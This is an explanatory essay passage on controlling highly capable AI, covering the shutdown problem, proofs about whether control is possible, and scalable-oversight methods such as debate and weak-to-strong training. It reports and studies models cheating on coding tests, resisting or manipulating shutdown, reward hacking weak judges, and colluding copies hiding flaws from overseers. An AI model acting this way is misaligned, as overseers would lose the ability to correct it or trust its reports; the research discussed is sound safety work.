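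Another proposal, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), rewrites a system's goal so that the system acts as if it could refuse any shutdown request without penalty, but accepts the request when it comes. The system therefore has no reason to prevent such requests while it works. In one experiment, language models had to write code that passed a set of tests. They cheated about 90 percent of the time and almost always got caught, but models given the rewritten goal in their instructions did not try to avoid the resulting shutdown. This shows that models can act on such a goal when their instructions describe it. It is harder to know whether training could make it the real goal of a much more capable system.

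### The off-switch game

All these methods are meant to stop a system from minding shutdown. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) instead identify uncertainty as a reason a system might want people to be able to switch it off. A robot that wants to benefit a person, but isn't sure what would benefit them, can treat that person's decision to switch it off as evidence that it was about to make a mistake.

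In the game, the robot can take an action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off. Suppose, for illustration, that the action has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40 percent chance of being worth −20, and that switching off is worth 0.

1. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2 on average.
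2. Switching off is worth 0.
3. Asking a human who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6, because the human allows the action only when it is good.

The robot does best by asking, even if the human makes some mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, asking is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e, or 6 − 14e. Asking is better than switching off as long as e is below 3/7, or about 43 percent.

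The robot tolerates so many mistakes because it is so unsure whether the action is good. The next table keeps the values of +10 and −20 but changes the probability that the action is good.

| Chance that the action is good | Robot's best option without asking | Human error rate above which it stops asking |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | Switch itself off | 43 percent |
| 80 percent | Act | 33 percent |
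| 95 percent | Act | 9.5 percent |
| 99 percent | Act | 2 percent |

If the robot already knows the action's value for certain, it gains nothing by asking a human, and any chance of human error makes asking worse than deciding alone. Sometimes people would want it to decide alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. But a system far better than people at predicting consequences might judge its overseers to be as unreliable as the toddler. It could be wrong about this, and its overconfidence would then make it hard to correct.

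Designers could keep the robot uncertain, but this makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. In the game, the robot can learn what people want only from the human's decision. If it had other sources, it might have a reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. A superhuman scientist could presumably learn a great deal about people from their writing and behaviour.

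Superhuman persuasion would make the human's decision less informative. If the robot describes its plan so convincingly that the human approves it whether or not it is harmful, asking is worth −2, the same as acting without asking. A robot that wanted to benefit the human would have a reason to avoid this, because an independent judgement is worth 8 points more than automatic approval. But it would have to notice that it was swaying the human and find a way to explain its plan without doing so.

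The robot must also be uncertain about what counts as a good outcome. Soares and colleagues imagine a system whose goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction and which is unsure what satisfies them. Its programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are unhappy. The system might respond to its uncertainty by studying whether opiates or stimulants work better. It might still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because its programmers would want to correct the goal itself, which it does not doubt.

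### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems that cover a wider range of systems than those of Soares and colleagues. In rough terms, they are:

1. A system that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and a system that prefers the opposite will try to cause it.
2. A system that distinguishes between good and bad results well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
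3. The more patient a system is, the more it will give up now to influence the button later.

Imagine a system that discovers facts. It can run for a short or a long time, and either way it finds between zero and five facts and prefers to find more. Suppose it has no preference between a short run with three facts and a long run with four. If its preferences are complete, meaning it can rank any two options or count them as exactly equal, it must prefer a long run with five facts to that short run. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and it can lack a preference in at most six of them. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to care when it shuts down.

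The theorem about patience is similar. Suppose the system would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and regards being shut down tomorrow as no better or worse than discovering nothing tomorrow. It will give up today's 50 facts if this prevents tomorrow's shutdown and lets it find the 101. Designers could make it care less about the future, but a system that won't give up 50 facts today for 101 tomorrow isn't much use as a scientist. A system that surpassed every human at running long research projects would have to be very patient, so the theorem is especially relevant to it.

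Among other things, the theorems assume that the system cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Thornley presents the theorems as a guide for designers, who need to find an assumption that a useful system could violate safely.

### When people ask it to stop

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks the theorems leave out the most important event, somebody asking the system to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat the disgusting things it finds on walks than leave them, but it drops them when told to. Similarly, a system might generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when asked.

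A request to stop could change the system's choice in two ways. It is evidence that carrying on might be disastrous, especially if people explain how worried they are. And if the system cares about people's wishes, ignoring a request is worse by its own standards than carrying on when nobody has objected. Thorstad accepts that developers may fail to build AI that always does what people want. But he thinks that is very different from building AI so indifferent to people that it would cause a catastrophe after they had begged it to stop.

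He also criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about systems in unfamiliar situations. The theorem assumes that a system is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training, whatever that goal would have it do in situations the training didn't include. Thorstad compares this to supposing that someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes might be as likely as not to steal an albino one. Modern AI systems generalise much better than this assumption implies.

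These are good reasons not to treat the theorems as predictions, but they are less reassuring about a system with superhuman abilities. A request is useful evidence only if the people making it know something the system doesn't, and greater scientific ability would undermine that condition in the off-switch game. A system that cares about people's wishes could still care as its abilities grow, but then safety depends on training having produced that concern. The most important case is one in which the system could resist successfully, and developers can't safely include a real example of that in training.

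### Training it to accept correction

Developers can also try to teach a system directly that it should accept correction. They could put it in situations where it can block a shutdown button and reward it for leaving the button alone. Thornley gives two reasons why this can't provide much assurance.

A system trained to accept shutdown may learn a narrower lesson than its developers intended. Besides blocking a shutdown button, it could prevent shutdown by hiding behaviour that people would dislike, making promises or threats, getting another system to help, or building a decoy button. Developers can train against each method they think of, but the system might then learn to avoid only those. A system with superhuman scientific and persuasive ability would be unusually good at finding methods the developers had missed.

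The lesson may also be too weak. An aversion that prevents resistance in every test might fail when the system gets a chance to achieve far more of its goal than it could in training.

Some developers also publish written rules that ask their models to accept correction. A rule can cover methods nobody has thought of, since "do not undermine your overseers" applies to decoy buttons even if it doesn't mention them. Language models understand such rules well, and more capable models should understand them better, but a model can understand a rule without being motivated to follow it. In tests that Thorstad describes, an explicit instruction to allow shutdown cut resistance to 2 percent or less in two leading models but only to 72 percent in a third. Researchers are building more tests of this kind, including *ShutdownMod* (2026), which checks whether agents stop when an authorised operator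 asks. Passing such a test is weaker evidence when a system can recognise the test and has a reason to pass.

### Not caring how long it runs

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) suggests training systems to have incomplete preferences. A system could prefer one outcome to another when both end in shutdown at the same time, but would have no preference between outcomes that end in shutdown at different times. The proposal is meant as a third line of defence, in case a system has bad goals and no reliable aversion to resisting shutdown.

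People often have incomplete preferences. Someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. If they had ranked pistachio and mint as exactly equal, adding the chips would have made them prefer the mint. In Thornley's proposal, no improvement is big enough to make the system prefer a longer run to a shorter one.

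Thornley illustrates this with a system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It can either let people shut it down or spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting.

| Choice | Paperclips if it shuts down early | Paperclips if it shuts down late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90 percent chance) | 3 (10 percent chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10 percent chance) | 2 (90 percent chance) | 1.8 |

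A system that maximises its average number of paperclips resists shutdown. A system with Thornley's preferences compares the choices separately for each shutdown time. In both cases, allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip than resisting does, so it allows shutdown, even though nobody would want it to have the goal of making paperclips.

To train a system this way, developers give it the same choice many times, without letting it remember its earlier choices, and reduce its reward for repeatedly picking the same running time. It earns the most reward by choosing between running times at random and then working as well as possible in the time it has. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al., 2025) showed that this works for simple agents moving around a grid.

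*Towards shutdownable agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiments to neural-network agents and four fairly small language models. On grids they had never seen, the neural-network agents collected about 74 percent of the coin value available in the running time they chose, while conventionally trained agents collected 64 to 67 percent. The language models also learned to vary their choice of running time.

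The more important test was whether the language models would accept a lower score to delay shutdown. In one example, a model writing a legal brief has a 65 percent chance of an early shutdown. It can cut this to 25 percent by spending time on a script. Doing so lowers the brief's score by two points whenever shutdown comes, but raises the average score from 5.1 to 5.5 because an early shutdown becomes less likely. Conventionally trained models took offers like this in 86 to 98 percent of their answers, and models trained by Thornley's method in 66 to 93 percent. The training had an effect, but all four models still usually took the offer. The models were also answering written questions, and an agent might act differently in the middle of a real task.

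Thorstad objects that the method makes systems less useful, because people often want a system to run longer so that it can do more good. Suppose a grid agent can press a button that gives it time to reach many more coins. An agent that doesn't care how long it runs presses the button only about half the time, however many coins it could gain. The agents' good scores in the experiments don't measure this loss, because they compare each agent only with what was possible in the time it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to measure usefulness in the ordinary sense.

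*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines Thornley's idea with the one behind the off-switch game. In its model, a robot is uncertain about people's preferences and can also receive an instruction to shut down. The combination might help where one idea fails, but both are harder to rely on as AI becomes more capable.

Greater capability helps Thornley's proposal in one respect. The proof assumes that a system always assigns some probability to every possible shutdown time and doesn't sacrifice anything for changes it has no preference about, and a competent system is more likely to meet these conditions. However, the preferences Thornley proposes do not guarantee that the system won't build other systems that resist shutdown. Thornley's method gives it no reason to use extra resources to hide those systems, so people might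 notice them in time.

The proof also assumes that resisting shutdown uses some of the system's resources. Disabling a button or copying itself to another server takes time and computing power, but persuasion might not. Suppose a system has to write a daily report to the official who can shut it down, and two versions are equally quick to write and equally good for its work. If one version would make the official less likely to press the button, a system with Thornley's preferences has no reason to choose or avoid it.

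## Whether control is provably impossible

A mathematical proof could establish that control is impossible, which failed designs can't do. Some computer scientists think a result from the 1930s provides such a proof.

### The halting problem

Some programs stop and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten stops, while one that counts upwards until it reaches the largest number never will. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program and every input, which of these will happen. Predicting it is known as the halting problem, and the proof is short:

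1. Suppose someone has written a perfect predictor.
2. Use it to build another program, called Contrary. Contrary takes the code of any program and runs the predictor to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input. Contrary then does the opposite: it runs forever if the prediction is "stops", and stops if the prediction is "runs forever".
3. Give Contrary its own code. Whatever the predictor outputs about Contrary is wrong.
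4. The predictor was therefore not perfect, and the same trick works against any other.

Running a program can show that it stops, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a program still running after a week might stop the next day.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as ever outputting the number 7. No program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as its length.

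### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021, applied the halting problem to AI. They assume, for the sake of argument, that programmers can state exactly what counts as harming people. They then prove that no program could check every other program for harm:

1. Take any program T and any input I. Nobody needs to know whether T stops.
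2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I in isolation, where it can't affect anyone, and then runs a routine that harms people.
3. The harmful routine starts only after T has stopped. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
4. A perfect harm-checker, applied to HaltHarm, would reveal whether T stops.
5. This would work for every T and I, so the checker would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so no perfect harm-checker exists.

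The proof is correct, but the paper's title goes much further. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting when it would harm people "and allows it otherwise". Because of that second condition, a guard who blocks every harmful program and a few harmless ones has failed, although nobody gets hurt.

The proof also doesn't depend on intelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligent machine as a programmable one that takes in information about the world, acts on the world, and can run any program. Apart from its limited memory, an ordinary laptop with an internet connection fits that definition. They acknowledge that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a nuclear war, and that people sensibly use their phones anyway. They doubt that people could be as confident about using a superintelligence. That doubt is reasonable,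 but it is based on what a superintelligence might be able to do, which the theorem doesn't address.

### Refusing whatever lacks a proof

Some gatekeepers already avoid the problem by approving only programs they can prove safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. Its verifier rejects any program it can't prove safe, including some harmless ones.

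Every reliable gatekeeper of this kind has to reject some safe programs. One example is a program that searches for a proof of its own safety that the gatekeeper would accept, and unlocks a bank vault if it finds one. If the gatekeeper accepts only sound proofs, no such proof can exist, because finding it would make the program unsafe. The program therefore searches forever without unlocking the vault, so it is safe, but the gatekeeper can never approve it.

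Less contrived safe programs can also be hard to approve. Pérez-Acle describes one that goes through the even numbers above 2 and does something forbidden if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026, is true. A gatekeeper can refuse this program with little loss, since anyone searching for such numbers can leave out the forbidden step.

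Most programs are much easier to judge. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short random programs, of which about 1.6 percent did something forbidden. Watching each program for 128 steps caught every one known to be unsafe. The difficult cases are mainly programs designed to defeat the checker. An AI better than any human at computer science could presumably write such programs, but a gatekeeper that requires proof of safety would reject them.

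A time limit also makes the question answerable. One can find out whether a program would unlock the vault within an hour by running it for an hour somewhere without a vault. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than running the program in every case, because a program could run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted.

### Proofs about particular programs

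The theorems also don't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. Formal verification does this by stating a property mathematically and proving that the program has it. An operating system's kernel, for example, is the core program that controls what other programs may do. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists seL4, finished in 2009, as the first general-purpose operating system kernel with such a proof.

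Verifying seL4 took 20 person-years, and for a long time few other projects could commit that much labor. AI has greatly reduced the work required. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Nobody has to trust Claude, because a computer can check each proof, just as it could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

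EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 small test programs that use the libraries, which is narrower than "123 secure libraries" might suggest. They show that these programs won't crash on any input under 64 megabytes when run on a mathematical model of one type of chip running Linux. They don't cover larger inputs, or a real chip that behaves differently from the model.

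Every formal proof depends on assumptions like these. In November 2026, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported proofs of the main security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. AI agents at Google DeepMind wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines describing how the chip works and what "secure" means. The proof checker would catch errors in the proofs, but people have to find any errors in the 26,000 lines themselves, and those errors could make the proofs worthless. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, therefore think the hard part of verification is now correctly describing the system and the property being proved.

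### Why "harmless" is different from "won't crash"

The property people care about most in a neural network is that it will not harm anyone, and nobody knows how to define that in a form a computer could check. A crash can be defined by describing only the computer, but harm also depends on the people affected. The same advice to take a dose of medicine can save one patient and kill another. A complete definition would have to describe everyone the system might affect and how they would react to what it told them.

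Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, show how much depends on this definition. They imagine a "judge", a program that takes an AI system's input and output and determines whether the output is acceptable. A perfect judge would be hard to write, but with one, developers wouldn't need to prove anything about the network. They could run the judge on each output and replace anything it rejected with a harmless message. This works for any system that is guaranteed to finish its calculation, such as a standard neural network.

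Alfonseca and colleagues assume that programmers can state exactly what harm is, which may be harder than checking for it. Their theorem shows that checking would be imperfect even if that problem were solved.

Even a precisely defined property can be hard to prove for a large network. Programmers write ordinary software in parts with known purposes, so a proof can handle one part at a time. A network, however, consists of many numbers that nobody designed individually. Melo and colleagues note that one could, in principle, test every possible input, but an input of L bits has 2^L possible values. At 300 bits, or about 40 characters of text, there are more possible inputs than atoms in the observable universe.

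Developers can more easily prove things about the software around a network, such as that nothing the network outputs can change files outside one folder. Such a proof would improve confinement and hold whatever the network's goals were. But it would not cover the people who can change the folder's permissions, and a persuasive system could try to win them over. A system better at science than humans might also discover ways in which the real chip differs from the mathematical model used in the proof.

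A proof about one version of a system might not apply to the next. In reply to Melo and colleagues, Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that people can in principle check a single fixed system. But the paper uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can determine, for every self-modifying system, whether it will still be safe after its next change. It concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have lasting certification, though this doesn't mean that other systems are unsafe.

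That conclusion is too strong, because the theorem applies only to methods of self-modification that would make at least one safe system unsafe. A program could keep getting better at chess while verified software stopped every version from writing outside its folder. More generally, developers could let a system adopt only changes proven safe, though it would miss some good ones.

### Yampolskiy's wider case

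Roman Yampolskiy's argument that AI is uncontrollable does not depend only on the halting problem. In *On Controllability of AI*, he accepts that people can completely control a simple program, such as one that plays noughts and crosses. His concern is superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He argues that none of his four types of control, which he illustrates with the self-driving car, can guarantee both safety and control:

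- Under explicit control, the AI takes orders literally. Someone could order it to "Disobey!", and it can't obey that order without disobeying it.
- Under delegated control, the AI decides what is best for people, which leaves the AI in charge. If it followed the wishes of a wiser future humanity, it might impose values that people today would reject.
- Implicit and aligned control lie between these extremes. People give up some control in return for some safety, or the reverse, and can't be certain of either.

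The "Disobey!" paradox also applies to human butlers, and nobody concludes that they are uncontrollable. If a car responds to the order with an error message, its owner can still steer it, repair it and switch it off. The trade-off between control and safety is a more serious point, since a machine that always obeys will also obey foolish or malicious orders. But although the trade-off rules out having complete control and complete safety together, it does not rule out having enough of both.

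Yampolskiy thinks anything short of guaranteed safety is inadequate when a mistake could cause human extinction, because nobody could learn from it. As Truong and colleagues reconstruct his argument, guaranteeing permanent safety would mean writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. He compares this to building a perpetual motion machine.

A constant 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe each year adds up to about 10 percent over a century and 63 percent over a thousand years. But if the annual risk started at 0.1 percent and halved every year, the total would never exceed 0.2 percent. Long-term safety is therefore possible without eliminating the risk if it keeps falling quickly, but nobody has shown how to achieve that for a system that keeps becoming more capable.

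Yampolskiy also cites impossibility results from other fields. One is Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's theorem that the simplest regulator that controls a system as well as possible must be a model of that system. He argues that people can't control a superintelligence because they can't model it. But the theorem is about the best possible regulation, and some kinds of control require much less. Anyone can unplug a chess computer without predicting its moves. Knowing when to unplug a superintelligence would be harder and would require at least some understanding of what it was doing.

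Several of the people Yampolskiy quotes disagree with him. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks that not yet knowing how to align AI is only weak evidence that it is impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, but he said he would feel "very relaxed" about humanity's chances if people had 200 years to work on the problem and no penalty for failure. He is pessimistic because he thinks people will have too little time and no second chance, and no theorem in computer science settles whether he is right about either.

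### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy observes that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before spending money on it, and that nobody has published a proof that the control problem is solvable. According to *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI*, he challenges anyone who thinks superintelligence can be controlled indefinitely to prove it mathematically or in a peer-reviewed paper.

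This does not show that control is impossible. That claim needs its own proof, and without a proof on either side, the question remains open.

The challenge is more persuasive as a rule for deciding what to build. Developers choose the risk and know most about their systems, while much of the harm would fall on people who never agreed to it. Drug companies must similarly show that a medicine is acceptably safe before they can sell it. The verifier that rejects unproven programs applies a strict version of this rule.

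But drug regulators accept evidence from trials. If AI regulators insisted on a mathematical proof of harmlessness, no developer could provide one, because nobody can yet state the theorem that would have to be proved. The requirement would amount to a ban on superintelligence. Yampolskiy might be happy with that, since he wants companies to build narrow tools for particular problems, such as curing breast cancer. Anyone who would allow more than narrow tools has to decide what evidence short of proof is enough, and who could judge that evidence if the system knew more science than any of the judges.

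## Whether weaker overseers can supervise a stronger system

If an AI system surpassed every human at science, its overseers would have to judge work that none of them could have done. They would have to decide whether to accept its proposals, such as a new drug or a design for its successor, and score its answers during training. Scoring mistakes may do more damage, because a system rewarded for convincing errors learns to make more of them.

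Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to let weaker overseers judge the work of a stronger system.

### When checking is easier than doing

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes most people a while, but anyone can check that 89 × 97 equals 8,633. Checking is easy here because success has an exact definition and the answer contains everything the checker needs. The same is true of a computer-checked proof but not of a research strategy, which has no exact definition of success and doesn't contain everything needed to judge it.

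Overseers usually want to know that a piece of work has no serious flaw. This is harder to establish than whether the work does what its author promised, and an author who wants to hide a flaw can put it where overseers are least likely to look.

One solution is to have a capable AI system search another system's work for flaws and report what it finds, so that people only have to check the report. But if the searching system is as capable as the one that produced the work, people may have no more reason to trust it.

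### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for weaker overseers to supervise stronger systems. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers in front of a weaker judge, and each earns its reward by convincing the judge. Neither has to be trustworthy, because each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first system defends the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a single step, which uses a library of ready-made code. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the documentation describes a different version. A judge can settle the argument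 by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

Complexity theory, which studies how much work problems require, shows how far this could go in principle. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about the result of a long calculation in which each step combines two earlier yes-or-no values into a new one.

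1. Alice writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob either accepts the calculation or points to one step whose result doesn't follow from its two inputs.
3. The judge checks only that step.

If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob wins by pointing to it. If every step is right, he has no error to point to. For a calculation with s steps, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits: log₂ s to learn which step Bob means, one for its result and two for its inputs. That is 23 bits for about a million steps and only 33 for about a billion.

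This result assumes that Bob catches every error and that the judge makes no mistakes. It also requires a question that breaks down into steps with definite answers, and a question like "Is this research plan wise?" may not.

Debate relies on one debater finding the other's errors, which is a serious weakness in practice. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into many hard claims, at least one of which must be false, though neither side can tell which. The honest debater then knows that the argument is wrong but can't point to the flaw, and loses. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unplanned in early experiments with debate.

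In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' partial remedy, Bob gives each of Alice's claims a probability instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to show that one of his probabilities is too high or too low. If neither of them can find the flaw, Bob wins, so Alice gains nothing by making her argument hard to follow.

The method also rejects some correct arguments. Suppose an argument needs 100 independent claims to be true. If each claim has a 99.9 percent chance of being true, the whole argument has a 90 percent chance, but if each has a 99 percent chance, the whole argument has only a 37 percent chance. Nobody can estimate probabilities precisely enough to tell these cases apart reliably, so the method rejects arguments that depend on such small differences. This rule is sensible for safety, but a superhuman scientist might sometimes be right for reasons it could explain only through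 a long, fragile argument.

### Persuasion on both sides

A superhuman persuader could talk its overseers into anything. Debate addresses this risk by pitting it against an equally persuasive opponent, but this helps the judge only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions about science fiction stories that the AI debaters could read but the judges could not. In a comparison condition, the judge could question a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

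| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 60 percent correct | 78 percent | 88 percent |
| AI models | 48 percent correct | 54 percent | 76 percent |

Khan and colleagues then made the AI systems more persuasive, mainly by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. AI judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was. In debates, the added persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one.

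A tool in the experiment helped honest debaters by marking which quotations from the story were genuine, so they could produce evidence that their opponents couldn't forge. The debaters' only advantage over the judge was information, whereas a superhuman scientist might use reasoning that the judge couldn't follow even with all the evidence.

Later research gives more reason for doubt. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), arguing for the truth helped AI persuaders less than it helped human ones, which might mean that the advantage of truth shrinks as AI becomes more persuasive. But the participants were talking to an AI, not judging a debate between two, so the result fits what Khan and colleagues found for single advisers and doesn't contradict their result for debates.

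For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people judge AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect.

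Only one side used the tricks in each debate. Two systems trained to win would probably both learn them, and the effects might roughly cancel out, though the judge would then have more rhetoric to discount. The bigger danger is that the debaters might not compete. The only opponent as capable as the science-and-persuasion system might be a copy of it. If the copies shared a goal that conflicted with people's, they could stage an argument about small flaws and not mention the serious one.

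### Which judges benefit

Human judges seem to benefit from debate even without a tool that verifies quotations. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on claims about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while talking to a single adviser made no significant difference. Accuracy started low partly because the study was designed so that about half the judges would begin with a false belief about the topic. Still, the judges were wrong more than 40 percent of the time after the debate, which would be alarming if they were deciding whether an AI system was safe.

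Weighting and combining several human judges' votes raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. But when similar judges discussed the case, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. In more varied panels, they gave up wrong answers more often.

AI judges are much cheaper than human ones and could check far more work, but the evidence for them is mixed. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, although this could be due to chance. Panels of judges don't necessarily help either. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small AI models as judges. Its best three-model panel was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single model, because the best judges made mostly the same mistakes.

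In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results. They paired strong models with weaker judges on programming and logic problems, and adding a critic helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once it had a critic to rely on.

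This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings, but it suggests that before relying on a critic, developers can usefully measure whether it spots errors better than the judge does and whether the judge checks what it says. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. A system better than any human at science could presumably be an excellent critic, but whether its judges could check its claims would depend on how far it could reduce a dispute to something they understood.

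These experiments all used debate to judge answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a model, which is closer to debate's original purpose. A weaker AI judge scored a stronger model's solutions to mathematics problems. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which developers call reward hacking, and its scores kept rising while its accuracy fell. When a critic attacked each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model's accuracy held up.

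The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. Length was also a large part of AI's advantage in persuading the public. But a word limit can keep a critic from explaining a complicated flaw, and serious flaws in advanced research may well be complicated.

### Weak-to-strong training

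Another approach relies on knowledge the stronger system already has. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on answers from weaker ones, including the wrong answers, to see whether the strong models would outperform the weaker ones. Elasky and colleagues cite the work as evidence that weak supervision can bring out strong abilities.

A student can outperform its teacher because it has already learned a great deal from other data, and the teacher's answers mainly show it which task to do. The student may learn the task even if the teacher makes random mistakes, because those mistakes have no pattern to learn. But if the teacher makes consistent mistakes, such as always preferring the more confident answer, the student can learn those too.

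Burns and colleagues measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the student's score when it trains on correct answers. A share of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a share of 1 means weak supervision worked as well as perfect supervision.

Kenton and colleagues use a similar measure for debate training. Their model reached 72.6 percent accuracy when it trained with the weak judge alone, 74.7 percent with debate, and 77.3 percent when it trained on correct answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45 percent of the gap, or (74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6).

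That calculation uses ordinary training under the weak judge as its baseline, whereas Burns and colleagues' measure starts from the teacher's own ability. The teacher here is the judge, which could solve 66.7 percent of the problems itself, so by that measure debate recovered about 76 percent of the gap and ordinary training about 56 percent. The share recovered therefore depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

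A high share recovered is also hard to interpret for a system that surpasses everyone, because researchers need correct answers to calculate it. They can get these for mathematics problems, but for questions that only the system can answer, they have to assume that a method that worked on easier questions still works.

Several later papers try to explain why the method works. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) treats it as a way to draw out knowledge the strong model already has, and *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) focuses on the pre-training that comes before it. Other researchers have combined the method with debate or asked whether it still works when the data change or contain misleading patterns.

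Misleading patterns matter most for control. Human judges tend to approve of convincing answers, so a student might learn to give answers that people would approve of instead of true ones. The two are usually the same on questions people understand, so training on those questions would do little to show which the system had learned. The agent and the coin raised the same problem, but here the student may understand its teachers' weaknesses better than they do. The method also relies on drawing out what a system knows, and a system with conflicting goals could have a reason to withhold some of it.

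### Chains of overseers

People might be able to supervise a far stronger system indirectly, by starting with one only slightly more capable than they are and, once they trust it, using it to supervise the next, and so on. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how likely this is to work at every step.

They had AI models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini", and rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If G is the Guard's rating and H is Houdini's:

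chance that the Guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a Guard who is 400 points behind wins one game in 11.

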